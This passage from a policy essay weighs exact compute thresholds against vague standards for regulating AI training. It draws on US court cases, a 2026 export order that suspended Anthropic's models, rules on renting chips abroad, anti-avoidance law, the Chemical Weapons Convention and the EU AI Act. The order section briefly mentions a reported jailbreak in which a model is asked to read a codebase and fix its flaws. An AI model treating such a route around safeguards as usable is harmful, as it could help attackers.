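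*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) applied the same reasoning to a law covering crimes that by their nature involve "a substantial risk" of physical force. The government had tried to deport James Dimaya, a permanent resident from the Philippines, under that law after two burglary convictions. Deportation is not a criminal punishment, but the Court used its strictest vagueness test because the consequences are so severe. An AI authority with the power to take away a company's chips or recommend sabotage could also impose severe consequences.

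American courts might still uphold a ban on "unreasonably dangerous training". In *Johnson* the Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that punish a defendant whose actual conduct created a substantial risk. It also tolerates more vagueness in business regulation. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) it let a village require a licence to sell goods "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, partly because a business can read the law in advance and ask officials what it means, as a large AI developer can.

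But judging a training run that has ended harmlessly would be close to the exercise that failed in *Johnson*. With no injury to point to, officials would have to imagine what usually happens when someone trains such a model, and experts disagree widely about that.

### Fuller's king

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller explained in *The Morality of Law* (1964) why such defects matter even when nobody means to abuse them. In his story, a well-meaning king named Rex fails in eight ways to make law. At first Rex decides disputes one by one, and nobody can find a pattern in his decisions. Then he writes a code but keeps it secret. When his subjects complain, he offers to settle each year's disputes at the start of the next, with the benefit of hindsight, but they reply that they need to know the rules before they act. Later he publishes a code that neither citizens nor lawyers can understand.

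Fuller concludes that laws should, among other things, be public, clear and not retroactive. He presents these partly as matters of craftsmanship, since people cannot obey a command that they cannot find or understand, or that is issued after they have acted. This matters in practice for an AI authority, because a prohibition cannot stop a catastrophic training run if developers learn about it afterwards.

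Fuller thought that a law could be clear without numbers. In his view, lawmakers could sometimes achieve clarity best by borrowing standards that people already use in ordinary life, and false precision could do more damage than honest vagueness. "Good faith" may be clear enough to merchants who share the customs of a trade, but AI developers have no comparable customs for interpreting "unreasonably dangerous".

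### The June order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, a few days after Anthropic released its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it received a letter about them from the US Commerce Department. The department did not publish the letter, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent it.

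The letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at that scale, so it switched the models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company believed officials had heard of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models, but wants a statute to govern that power and technical facts to justify its use.

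On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to the commerce secretary. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), describes the order as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence. They thought the department had used a regulation that allows such letters where there is an "unacceptable risk" of use by foreign military intelligence. They asked what standards the department had applied, whether it had judged every model by the same ones, and what would persuade it to lift the order.

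Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department regularly uses such letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The National Law Review notes that the only public record of the letter that stopped Nvidia's H20 sales in 2025 was the company's filing to investors, which reported a $5.5 billion charge.

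Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He added that an "is informed" letter does not need approval from the other departments that review licence applications.

There is a reasonable case for acting this way. Writing a regulation takes months, and customers already had access to these models. If someone had found a method that let anyone use them for hacking, publishing the details would have helped attackers.

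The department eased the order two weeks later. Tech Policy Press's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes a second letter that lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with added safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American institutions.

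These events are consistent with a real security problem that Anthropic then fixed, but also with pressure on a company the government disliked. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blames Anthropic's response to the problem and says the experience damaged trust. That suggests the company's attitude counted as well as its model. Without a published test, outsiders can't tell how much each mattered, or whether GPT-5.5 would have passed.

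The letter told Anthropic exactly what to do, but the power behind the order was so vague that Anthropic had no way to predict the letter would come.

Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in an executive order of June 2026. That process is voluntary and lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. A company that has just watched a competitor lose its two best products overnight may not feel free to decline. The National Law Review adds that OpenAI reportedly accepted a government right to approve some of its customers.

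A federal court blocked parts of the February measures within a month. The June order would have been harder to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review for arbitrary agency action. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated.

### The November rule on rented chips

In November the government published a rule that included a specific number. American regulations already barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but seemed to let them rent the same chips in other countries. Large data centres went up in Malaysia and neighbouring countries to serve them. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI computing capacity and a third of the capacity it can use to train the most advanced models, though it calls these numbers illustrative.

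The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule's aim is to stop anyone from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule, the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), warns that advanced models could help a hostile state develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber-espionage.

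Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will give certain companies access to more than 12 million points of processing power, measured as in earlier chip rules. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that pool their work count together towards the limit. ChinaTalk puts the limit at about 760 H100s, which could pass the 10^24 FLOP threshold of MIRI's proposed ban in about 39 days.

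An exporter can tell from the number when to apply for a licence, but not whether the bureau will grant it. The bureau decides case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that the rule lists no factors for deciding. The bureau expects about a hundred more applications a year.

The rule also exempts data centres that provide computing power only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which videos to show people. A system that generates content does not qualify, but the bureau will decide how to interpret and verify the difference. One company that runs two large data centres in Malaysia gets 69 percent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The bureau could let much of that business continue or end it, depending on how broadly it reads the exemption.

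### What the 2023 rule had always meant

Since October 2023, American regulations have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. In the most contentious passage of the November rule's introduction, the bureau declares that this requirement "is not, and has never been" limited to chips delivered to such a company. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the requirement also covers chips for a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the computing power. The bureau advises anyone who has broken the requirement to report themselves.

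A National Law Review article (2026) takes this to mean that the government has declared that renting to Chinese companies has been unlawful since 2023, though the declaration covers only chips exported for data centres that mainly serve such companies. An operator that brought in chips in 2024 and rented 60 percent of them to a Chinese company may now learn that the export was illegal. It could not have deliberately stayed below 50 percent, because nobody had published that figure.

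However, the bureau had also told companies that providing computing power remotely fell outside the export rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, cites an official opinion to this effect from 2009, reaffirmed in 2014. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. Congress has not passed the bill. Ryan Fedasiuk, a policy analyst who supports the new rule, told the Hindustan Times that the Commerce Department's legal office had once concluded that the department lacked this power.

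The bureau can answer that the old opinion was about a service, whereas the 2023 rule is about shipping chips. A data centre built in Malaysia mainly for one Chinese tenant arguably holds chips "for" that tenant. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about earlier data centres "contestable", which seems right.

American courts sometimes prevent agencies from doing this. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's findings that programmes on Fox and ABC were indecent, because the commission had tightened its policy on brief swearing and nudity only after they aired. Companies using rented chips might win a similar case, but they would have to risk prosecution or sue a bureau they depend on for licences.

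Some companies gave up business that no one had told them was illegal. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November after American officials expressed concern. The November rule also tightened controls on chips designed by Chinese companies and made abroad. The chipmakers TSMC and Samsung then began to hold back shipments even to phone makers such as Xiaomi, though ChinaTalk expects the government to eventually approve most phone chips. American officials may regard the cancelled lease as a success, but the delayed phone chips are more like the university laboratory's abandoned experiment.

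### Selective enforcement of exact rules

Officials can also choose their targets when the rules are exact. In 1940 Robert Jackson, then the US attorney general, warned federal prosecutors against picking a man first and then searching the law books for an offence. He worried that there were so many crimes on the books that a prosecutor could find at least a technical violation by almost anyone. A published speed limit of 100 gives the police the same power on a road where everyone drives at 110.

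Fuller's last requirement is that officials act in accordance with the rules they publish, and they can violate it with an exact rule as easily as with a vague one. Export law provided an example. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of chips and of the weights, or learned parameters, of advanced closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in force until November 2026. According to the National Law Review, the government could have resumed enforcement at any time without notice.

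An exact rule limits whom officials can target, provided that people can obey it. If three of ten developers exceed a published limit, officials who dislike one of the other seven can't use the limit against it. If they punish a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP and ignore one of 5 × 10^24, anyone who knows the two figures can see the favouritism. Both protections disappear when a rule is so strict or so complicated that everybody breaks it. An authority that set its registration limit too low might put most university computing departments in breach, and could then act against whichever ones it chose.

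A precise threshold can also be chosen to favour one company. The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 contained a provision for a corporation incorporated on 13 June 1917 with its principal place of business in Bartlesville, Oklahoma. The provision was precise but arbitrary, since only Phillips Petroleum fitted that description. A treaty could likewise set its limit just above what one member's favourite company was planning to train.

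Lobbying over numbers is normal. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use the 60-day comment period on the November rule to address the threshold of 12 million and the method of adding data centres together. The AI Diffusion Rule had allowed each customer 26.9 million points a year without a licence, and the bureau has not shown that danger begins at either figure. But a company that wants a higher number has to lobby for it before anyone applies the rule, and everyone who benefits gets the same number, whereas a company can lobby over a vague standard afterwards, in private and only for itself.

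### Predictable to whom?

In *The Fallacy of Legal Certainty* (2010), Raban rejects the assumption that exact rules are more predictable. He argues that its defenders confuse lawyers' predictions with most people's. Lawyers can easily predict how a judge will apply a clear rule to known facts, but most people never read the rule and expect the law to match what they already consider fair or normal.

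One of his examples is a Michigan law that let people claim insurance benefits only for losses in the year before they sued. An insurer corresponded with a customer for two years before denying his claim. The state's highest court applied the law as written, so the customer could not recover his older losses, even though he would have had to sue for them before he knew he had a reason to.

MIRI's draft treaty could surprise people in the same way. It counts chips in the same place as one cluster, so two unrelated research groups in one university building with nine H100s each would together exceed the limit of 16. Neither group would think it was running a cluster that the treaty requires it to register.

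Raban also thinks some situations have too many interacting parts for an exact rule. He borrows Fuller's example of a football team, in which moving one player changes the best position for all the others. The danger of an AI model is arguably like this, because it depends on how the training data, the method, the computing power and the safeguards combine. In 1962 a California court upheld a ban on "unfair" business practices for a similar reason, that no legislature could list every trick a dishonest trader might invent.

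Raban says that a standard is predictable when it copies norms that people already share. Most traders know roughly what it means to deceive a customer, but even specialists do not agree on what counts as dangerous training. Raban also concedes that insurance companies and other sophisticated parties study the law before they act. Frontier AI developers are sophisticated parties too, so his argument is stronger for university laboratories than for the companies that an authority would worry about most. For the laboratories, it supports leniency towards honest mistakes more than a vague limit, because a laboratory that does look up the law still benefits from finding a numerical limit.

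The argument also slightly favours the Bureau of Industry and Security. An ordinary reader of the 2023 rule might well have assumed that a data centre full of chips for ByteDance was "for" ByteDance, but lawyers who knew the 2009 opinion had more reason to expect the opposite.

### Standards without an independent court

In most countries precedent gradually turns a standard into a rule. A judge who has ruled that one solvent is hazardous will usually rule the same way about the next shipment, even if its owner has political connections. This doesn't always work. After eight years and five cases, the Supreme Court concluded that it could not make sense of the clause in *Johnson*, and the phrase "credible and reliable" in Lawson's case came from a state court that was trying to make the statute clearer.

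A global authority with no court above it could choose to follow its own earlier rulings, but nobody could force it to. The United Nations Security Council is the closest existing example. It can impose sanctions or authorise force when it finds a "threat to the peace", a phrase the UN Charter does not define. The Council has applied the phrase to Libya's refusal to hand over men suspected of bombing airliners and, in 2014, to an Ebola epidemic. When it authorised military intervention in Somalia in 1992, it stressed the "unique character" of the situation, which made the decision less useful as a precedent. It has never imposed sanctions on its five permanent members, each of which has a veto.

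The United States and China would have similar protection under MIRI's draft, because the Executive Council acts by consensus. A published threshold wouldn't remove that protection, but it would make a breach by either country easier for other governments to recognise. Under a vague standard, the Council could instead find that an American or Chinese training run had been reasonable.

National courts may intervene if nobody else does. In 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people associated with al-Qaeda, and governments froze his assets without showing him the evidence. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the European regulation that froze his assets, because he had had no chance to answer the accusations. The Security Council kept him on its list until 2012. AI companies in countries with independent courts could challenge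 the authority's orders in the same way, and if they succeeded, the orders would bind only their competitors in other countries.

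## Backing a published line with a standard

An authority can publish an exact limit and add an anti-avoidance rule, a standard that applies only to people who arrange their conduct to get round the limit. A developer that stays well below the limit then needs to know only the number, and officials use their judgement on the few cases that look like evasion. Other designs let officials add cases that the number misses, or put a zone of closer supervision below it. All of these designs restore some of the discretion that an exact limit removes.

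### Deposits of $9,500

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, under a law that Congress passed in 1970 to help catch criminals who use banks. Someone with $18,000 in cash could try to avoid the report by depositing $9,000 in the morning and $9,000 in the afternoon. But a bank must add up all the cash that it knows one person has paid in during a business day, according to eCFR's *Aggregation*, a page of the government's online regulations. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires shops and other businesses to add up related cash payments over 12 months.

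People can also plan around the daily window by making the second deposit the next day. So in 1986 Congress added a standard. The U.S. Code forbids anyone to "structure" a transaction for the purpose of evading the reports, even if the money itself is legal. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno. A week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment that large but could accept a cashier's check. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. He bought checks from several banks, each for less than $10,000, and a jury convicted him of structuring.

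The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) overturned Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The statute punished only "willful" violations, so the government had to prove that he knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the reports and wanted to avoid them. The majority thought people might structure for fairly innocent reasons, and imagined a shop owner who takes $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she thinks a report would make a tax audit more likely. It also recalled an 1862 tax on bank checks for $20 or more. The Court had seen nothing unlawful in avoiding that tax by paying a $20 debt with two $10 checks.

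Congress disagreed with the ruling and deleted the word "willfully" from the offence eight months later, in September 1994, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction*. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove only that the defendant meant to evade the reporting requirement.

The broader offence proved convenient for officials. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had used it to seize money. In 91 percent of 278 sampled investigations, the money came from a legal source. Most of the owners ran businesses such as restaurants, jewellery shops and petrol stations. The Justice Department had encouraged "quick hits", which took less time than cases against drug traffickers. Agents usually inferred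 the owner's purpose from the pattern of deposits and seized the money before questioning the owner. In 54 cases the owner had a reasonable explanation, which the agents mostly did not check.

One grocer kept his deposits below $10,000 because his insurance did not cover larger cash losses. Nine months after the IRS examined him and found no violation, it seized his money. It later dropped the case.

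Congress eventually narrowed the IRS's power to seize money for structuring. Under the U.S. Code, the agency may now take the money only if it came from an illegal source or if the owner was hiding another crime. An owner who asks for a hearing also gets the money back unless a court finds probable cause, normally within 30 days, according to the text in FindLaw's *Search and forfeiture of monetary instruments*.

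An AI authority would face fewer pointless cases of this kind. A report on a cash deposit only gives the government information, and most of the people who avoided it had nothing else to hide. But a developer that splits a forbidden training run into two lawful ones ends up with the forbidden model. If the limit is in roughly the right place, punishing the split prevents the harm the limit was meant to prevent. Inferring a purpose from a pattern would be just as risky, though, because careful, law-abiding developers would also do three runs at 95 percent of the limit.

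### How a standard can keep the rules short

Tax lawyers have long argued about anti-avoidance rules. In September 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted some shares that her company owned, but a dividend would have been taxed at a high rate. She set up a second company, moved the shares into it as a "reorganisation", which the tax code exempted, and dissolved it six days after creating it, which left her with the shares. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the Supreme Court accepted that she had followed the words of the statute but taxed her anyway, because the second company had no business purpose and the transaction was not what the statute meant by a reorganisation.

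In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), the legal scholar David Weisbach argued that a standard like this lets lawmakers write simpler rules. Kaplow's argument about costs implies that nobody should write a detailed rule for a rare transaction. Weisbach replied that in tax law a transaction does not stay rare once people discover it saves them money.

Suppose a short tax rule handles every common deal correctly but leaves untaxed an odd kind that makes up 0.1 percent of business. Once tax advisers notice the gap, they will disguise ordinary deals as the odd kind, which might grow to 10 percent of business. A legislature that relies on rules alone must therefore write rules for odd deals in advance, and each new rule has edges that advisers can exploit. If officials can instead tax any odd deal that exists only to save tax, advisers gain nothing by copying it, so the odd kind stays rare and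 the short rule is good enough.

The argument also applies well to limits on AI training. To close every gap with exact rules, a treaty would have to define what happens when a developer merges two models, resumes an old run, or trains on text that another model wrote, and any of these definitions might contain a new loophole. A treaty with an anti-avoidance rule could instead define an ordinary training run and leave unusual arrangements to officials.

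The drawback of adding a standard is that somebody must decide which arrangements are abusive. Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, observes that the traditional tests cover the facts of a taxpayer's case but not the statute that the taxpayer is using. Some judges consider the statute anyway, so the results are inconsistent. Choi would treat the tests as presumptions that the text or purpose of a particular tax law can rebut. In 2010 Congress wrote one of the tests into the tax code. A transaction must now change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on taxes, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. But Congress left the courts to decide when this test applies.

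These doctrines also usually work in only one direction. The government may look past the form of a transaction, but a taxpayer who chose the wrong form is generally bound by it. An authority that fears a catastrophe would probably want the same asymmetry. It could treat two small runs as one large run, but a developer could not argue that the limit was never meant to cover a harmless run above it.

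### Two layers in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, starts with a standard and then adds numbers. It treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A country can't escape the ban by inventing a new poison, because the ban doesn't depend on a list of chemicals.

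The treaty's second layer consists of three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may visit.

| Schedule | Examples | Main published quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | A country may hold at most 1 tonne in total, for permitted purposes |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | Plants declare above 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
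| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year, and inspections start above 200 tonnes |

A plant that makes 29 tonnes of phosgene for plastics is below the treaty's declaration threshold, so its owner does not have to declare the production. Making the same amount to fill bombs would still break the treaty, because the ban on weapons applies to any quantity.

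Chlorine is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, because the world uses large amounts of it to treat water and make plastics. International investigators still concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, and this could be called a chemical attack without amending the schedules.

The schedules can change without a full treaty amendment. A country sends its proposal to the Director-General of the treaty's organisation, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council then has 90 days to recommend a decision. If the Council recommends the change and no country objects within another 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days later. If a country objects, all the members decide, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus.

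Countries first used this procedure to change the schedules after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in March 2018 with a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which was not on any schedule. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed changes that October, and Russia proposed its own soon afterwards. The members adopted both proposals in November 2019, and the new entries took effect in June 2020. Two months later, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The organisation's laboratories found a substance that was similar to the new entries but not on the list, though the general ban still covered it.

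The change took effect about 20 months after it was proposed. In that time, a fixed limit on training compute would loosen about sixfold at the slowest of the three rates of progress given earlier, and about a hundredfold at the fastest. An AI treaty that copied this procedure would always lag behind that progress.

The general purpose criterion has also led to disputes. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of people, and more than 120 hostages died. The treaty permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and governments disagreed about whether that covered such a gas. In December 2021 a majority of the treaty's members decided that spraying chemicals of this type is inconsistent with law enforcement.

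MIRI's treaty also backs its numerical limits with a general ban on developing superintelligence "by any means". Scher and colleagues would presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build it, so the authority would not have to prove purpose in those cases. Below the limits it would, and purpose is harder to prove for AI than for chemicals. Inspectors who find phosgene in an artillery shell know what it is for, whereas a training run for a better chatbot may look just like one intended as a step towards superintelligence. The chemical treaty's test of types and quantities could help a little. A company that says it needs its chips for medical imaging, but has a hundred times as many as that work requires, should have to explain why.

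### A line that a developer can dispute

The EU's AI Act gives its numerical threshold less weight than either treaty gives its own. It reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has the capabilities to qualify if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that it will. The developer can argue in the notification that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply.

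The Commission can also designate a model below the line. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it must consider a published list of criteria. These include the size of the model, the quality of its data, its test results and how many people use it. Another is the model's impact on the European market, which the Act presumes to be large if at least 10,000 registered business users have access to the model.

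A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore avoids the presumption but can still be designated. That makes stopping there less valuable, which should reduce bunching just below the line. A developer far below the line can't be certain of its position either, although the list of criteria gives it a fair idea. The Commission has to give reasons for a designation, and the developer can challenge it in the EU's courts. After six months, a developer with new and detailed reasons can also ask the Commission to reconsider.

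Modified models also need a rule, because companies often adapt models that others have trained. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

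A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, used a fixed number for the same purpose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* says the bill would have covered any modification of a covered model that took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For an original model trained with 10^26 operations, the European and Californian compute thresholds are nearly the same. For one trained with 10^27, the European test lets a company add about ten times as much compute as the Californian one before it becomes responsible. Companies could also avoid the European threshold by splitting up the modification. Three companies in succession could each add slightly less than a third of the original compute, together roughly doubling the total, without any of them becoming the provider. The Commission could respond by designating the resulting model.

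The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began in August 2026. By early October it did not appear to have designated any model below the line or changed the 10^25 figure, so nobody can yet tell whether it would use its discretion cautiously.

The Act does at least let the Commission quickly revise the threshold itself to reflect better algorithms or hardware. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. American banking shows what can happen when nobody has to revise a number. The $10,000 reporting line dates from the early 1970s, when that sum bought what more than $80,000 buys today. Inflation has made the line stricter every year, so banks now report many ordinary transactions.

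ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a bill that would raise the reporting threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained that a proposed regulation had again left the threshold unchanged. Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reports that the responsible Treasury official said the department might still act. Politicians of both parties have left this threshold unchanged for half a century, even as it has become more burdensome. An AI threshold that becomes more permissive may be even harder to correct, because powerful companies would benefit from it, so a fixed date for reviewing it would help.

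### Margins before the line

Drafters can also require approval for runs well below the size they ban. MIRI's draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those above 10^22. The lower threshold makes violations much easier to prove. If the only offence were passing 10^24, an intelligence service that found a secret run of about that size would have to show that its estimate was not 20 or 40 percent too high. Under MIRI's draft, a developer that secretly stops at 9.9 × 10^23 is still in breach, because its run is 99 times the approval threshold, far more than any plausible measurement error could explain.

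The margin also makes splitting harder, because two unreported halves of a forbidden run would both be far above 10^22.

Within the zone, however, a developer needs permission. An earlier version of MIRI's treaty, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, let a developer go ahead if the authority did not answer within 30 days. The authority could extend that period as often as it liked, but the developer's government could appeal against excessive delay. The version by Scher and colleagues drops the deadline, so the American and Chinese inspectors can each stop anyone's project within the hundredfold margin.

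OpenAI uses a different kind of margin. Its safety policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and requires stronger safeguards for models that reach them. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it could not rule this out. It therefore treated the system as over its "High" threshold for biology and turned on the safeguards.

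Requiring a company to act unless it is almost certain a model is safe reverses the usual burden of proof. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if its true score on some test is above 60, and the measured score is typically off by 10 points. An inspector who must be almost certain the model is dangerous before accusing anyone waits for a score of 80. A company that must be almost certain the model is safe acts once the score reaches 40. Between 40 and 80, whether anyone acts depends on who has the burden of proof.

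If a better test misses by only 5 points, that range shrinks to between 50 and 70. A developer whose model is harmless then has a reason to pay for better tests, because they would spare it unnecessary safeguards. Under the inspector's rule, by contrast, a developer with a dangerous model gains from bad tests.

The precautionary rule works for OpenAI because a mistake only means adding some extra safeguards, and because OpenAI decides what it can rule out. The same rule would be extremely strict as a criterion for a global ban. Almost every frontier model would fail, because the available tests can't certify any of them as safe. An authority could sensibly use the strict rule to decide whether to inspect or delay a run, and the lenient one to decide whether to punish someone.

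### One run of 9 × 10^23 and two of 6 × 10^23

Suppose an authority bans training above 10^24 FLOP. One developer trains a model with 9 × 10^23. Another trains a model with 6 × 10^23, saves it, and later continues training it with another 6 × 10^23, for a total of 1.2 × 10^24.

| Law | One run of 9 × 10^23 | Two runs of 6 × 10^23 on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Line only | Lawful | Lawful |
| Line with aggregation | Lawful | Unlawful |
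| Line with a purpose standard | Lawful | Unlawful if the developer split the training to avoid the limit |
| Standard only | Depends on how dangerous officials think it is | Depends on how dangerous officials think it is |

With the line alone, the second developer can build a model that the law was meant to prevent without breaking any rule. Aggregation closes that gap regardless of anyone's intent. The authority has to define what it adds together, and the obvious choice is all the computation that went into one model, no matter who paid for it or when it took place. Because this total has no time limit like the bank's business day, a developer can't avoid the rule by waiting until next year. The rule also doesn't affect a developer that trains two separate models with 6 × 10^23 each.

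But aggregation can also catch companies that weren't trying to evade the ban. The second 6 × 10^23 might come from a different company, which downloaded a model whose maker never disclosed its training compute. That company would have no way of knowing it had broken the ban. A purpose standard would spare it, along with a developer that finished its first run, found the model disappointing, and decided six months later to train it further. However, the resulting model is just as capable as one whose training was split deliberately, and a well-advised developer could disguise a deliberate split by writing memos that call the first model disappointing.

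It therefore seems better to use aggregation to decide whether the authority may stop the training or take away the model, and purpose to decide whether it should punish anyone. This would also address the Supreme Court's concern in *Ratzlaf*. The authority could begin by ordering a developer to stop, which would be a small burden on an honest one, and anyone who continued after that could hardly claim not to know the law.

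A developer's purpose would probably be easier to prove than a shopkeeper's was. A large training run leaves plans, budgets and code, and a developer in MIRI's monitored zone hands over its code before training starts. If a January plan has one run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and a March plan splits it into two halves, inspectors don't have to guess the purpose from the pattern of runs. MIRI's draft may even ban the second half outright, since it prohibits any later training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP.

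The run of 9 × 10^23 is lawful in the first three rows even if the developer first wanted to use 1.5 × 10^24 and cut the run back because of the ban. Similarly, at least in principle, structuring law makes it an offence to split an $18,000 deposit in two but does not punish someone who has only $9,000 to deposit. A purpose standard that punished people for stopping short of the line would punish them for obeying it, and they could no longer rely on the published number to know what was lawful.

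That leaves a gap if the single run uses a much more efficient method and produces a model as capable as one that used to take 10^25 operations. Only the last row can cover that model, and only if officials recognise the danger. An authority that keeps the published line can use a power like the Commission's to designate the model or the method as dangerous from then on. The developer would have to stop using it, but would not have broken the law by training the model.

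### Procedures that restrain the standard

The harm from the added discretion depends largely on procedure. The auditors who examined the IRS seizures found that cases with very similar facts had ended differently. They could discover this only by reading the files, and the IRS delayed them by wrongly marking many documents as secret grand jury material. If officials publish their reasons for every decision, with dangerous technical details removed, outsiders can compare cases themselves. In the earlier treaty draft, the authority keeps details of declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation, and must then give all member states enough information to judge for themselves. The later draft shares information on declared runs with the United States and China, but its article on training has no similar requirement for the other member states.

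A developer could also ask the authority for a ruling before it acts. The IRS gives taxpayers private rulings on planned transactions and publishes them without the names. But for years it has refused to rule on whether a transaction passes the test that Congress enacted in 2010, the question taxpayers most need answered. Officials fear, with some reason, that advisers would use a series of questions to find the edge of the standard. An AI authority with a few dozen large applicants could limit this by answering only questions about real projects, submitted with full details of the plan, and by making each answer binding as long as the developer keeps to the plan. MIRI's draft requires its research division to answer questions about which research is restricted, but sets no deadline.

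A deadline matters only if something happens when officials miss it. Under the earlier draft, a missed deadline counted as approval, so an overworked authority might have let a dangerous run through. The later draft treats it as refusal, which lets inspectors block a project without acting or giving a reason. A compromise would be to send the case to a separate panel after 30 days without a decision, with a written statement of what the inspectors still want to know.

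New interpretations should apply only to later conduct. But a run can last for months, and if officials discover halfway through that a method is dangerous, they can't wait for the run to finish. They can stop it at once and still treat everything the developer did before that day as lawful. The stop order could lapse after 30 days unless the Council confirmed it, like the emergency changes to the limits in MIRI's draft.

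Outside review is the hardest part to arrange. Britain's general anti-abuse rule for taxes, in force since 2013, applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. Before using the rule, the tax authority must ask an advisory panel of independent experts for an opinion. The opinion is not binding, but courts must take it into account, and the panel publishes it without the taxpayer's name. An AI authority could have a similar panel of scientists from countries outside its Council. Its opinions would carry less weight because no court would consider them, but a government that acted against an opinion would have to do so in public.

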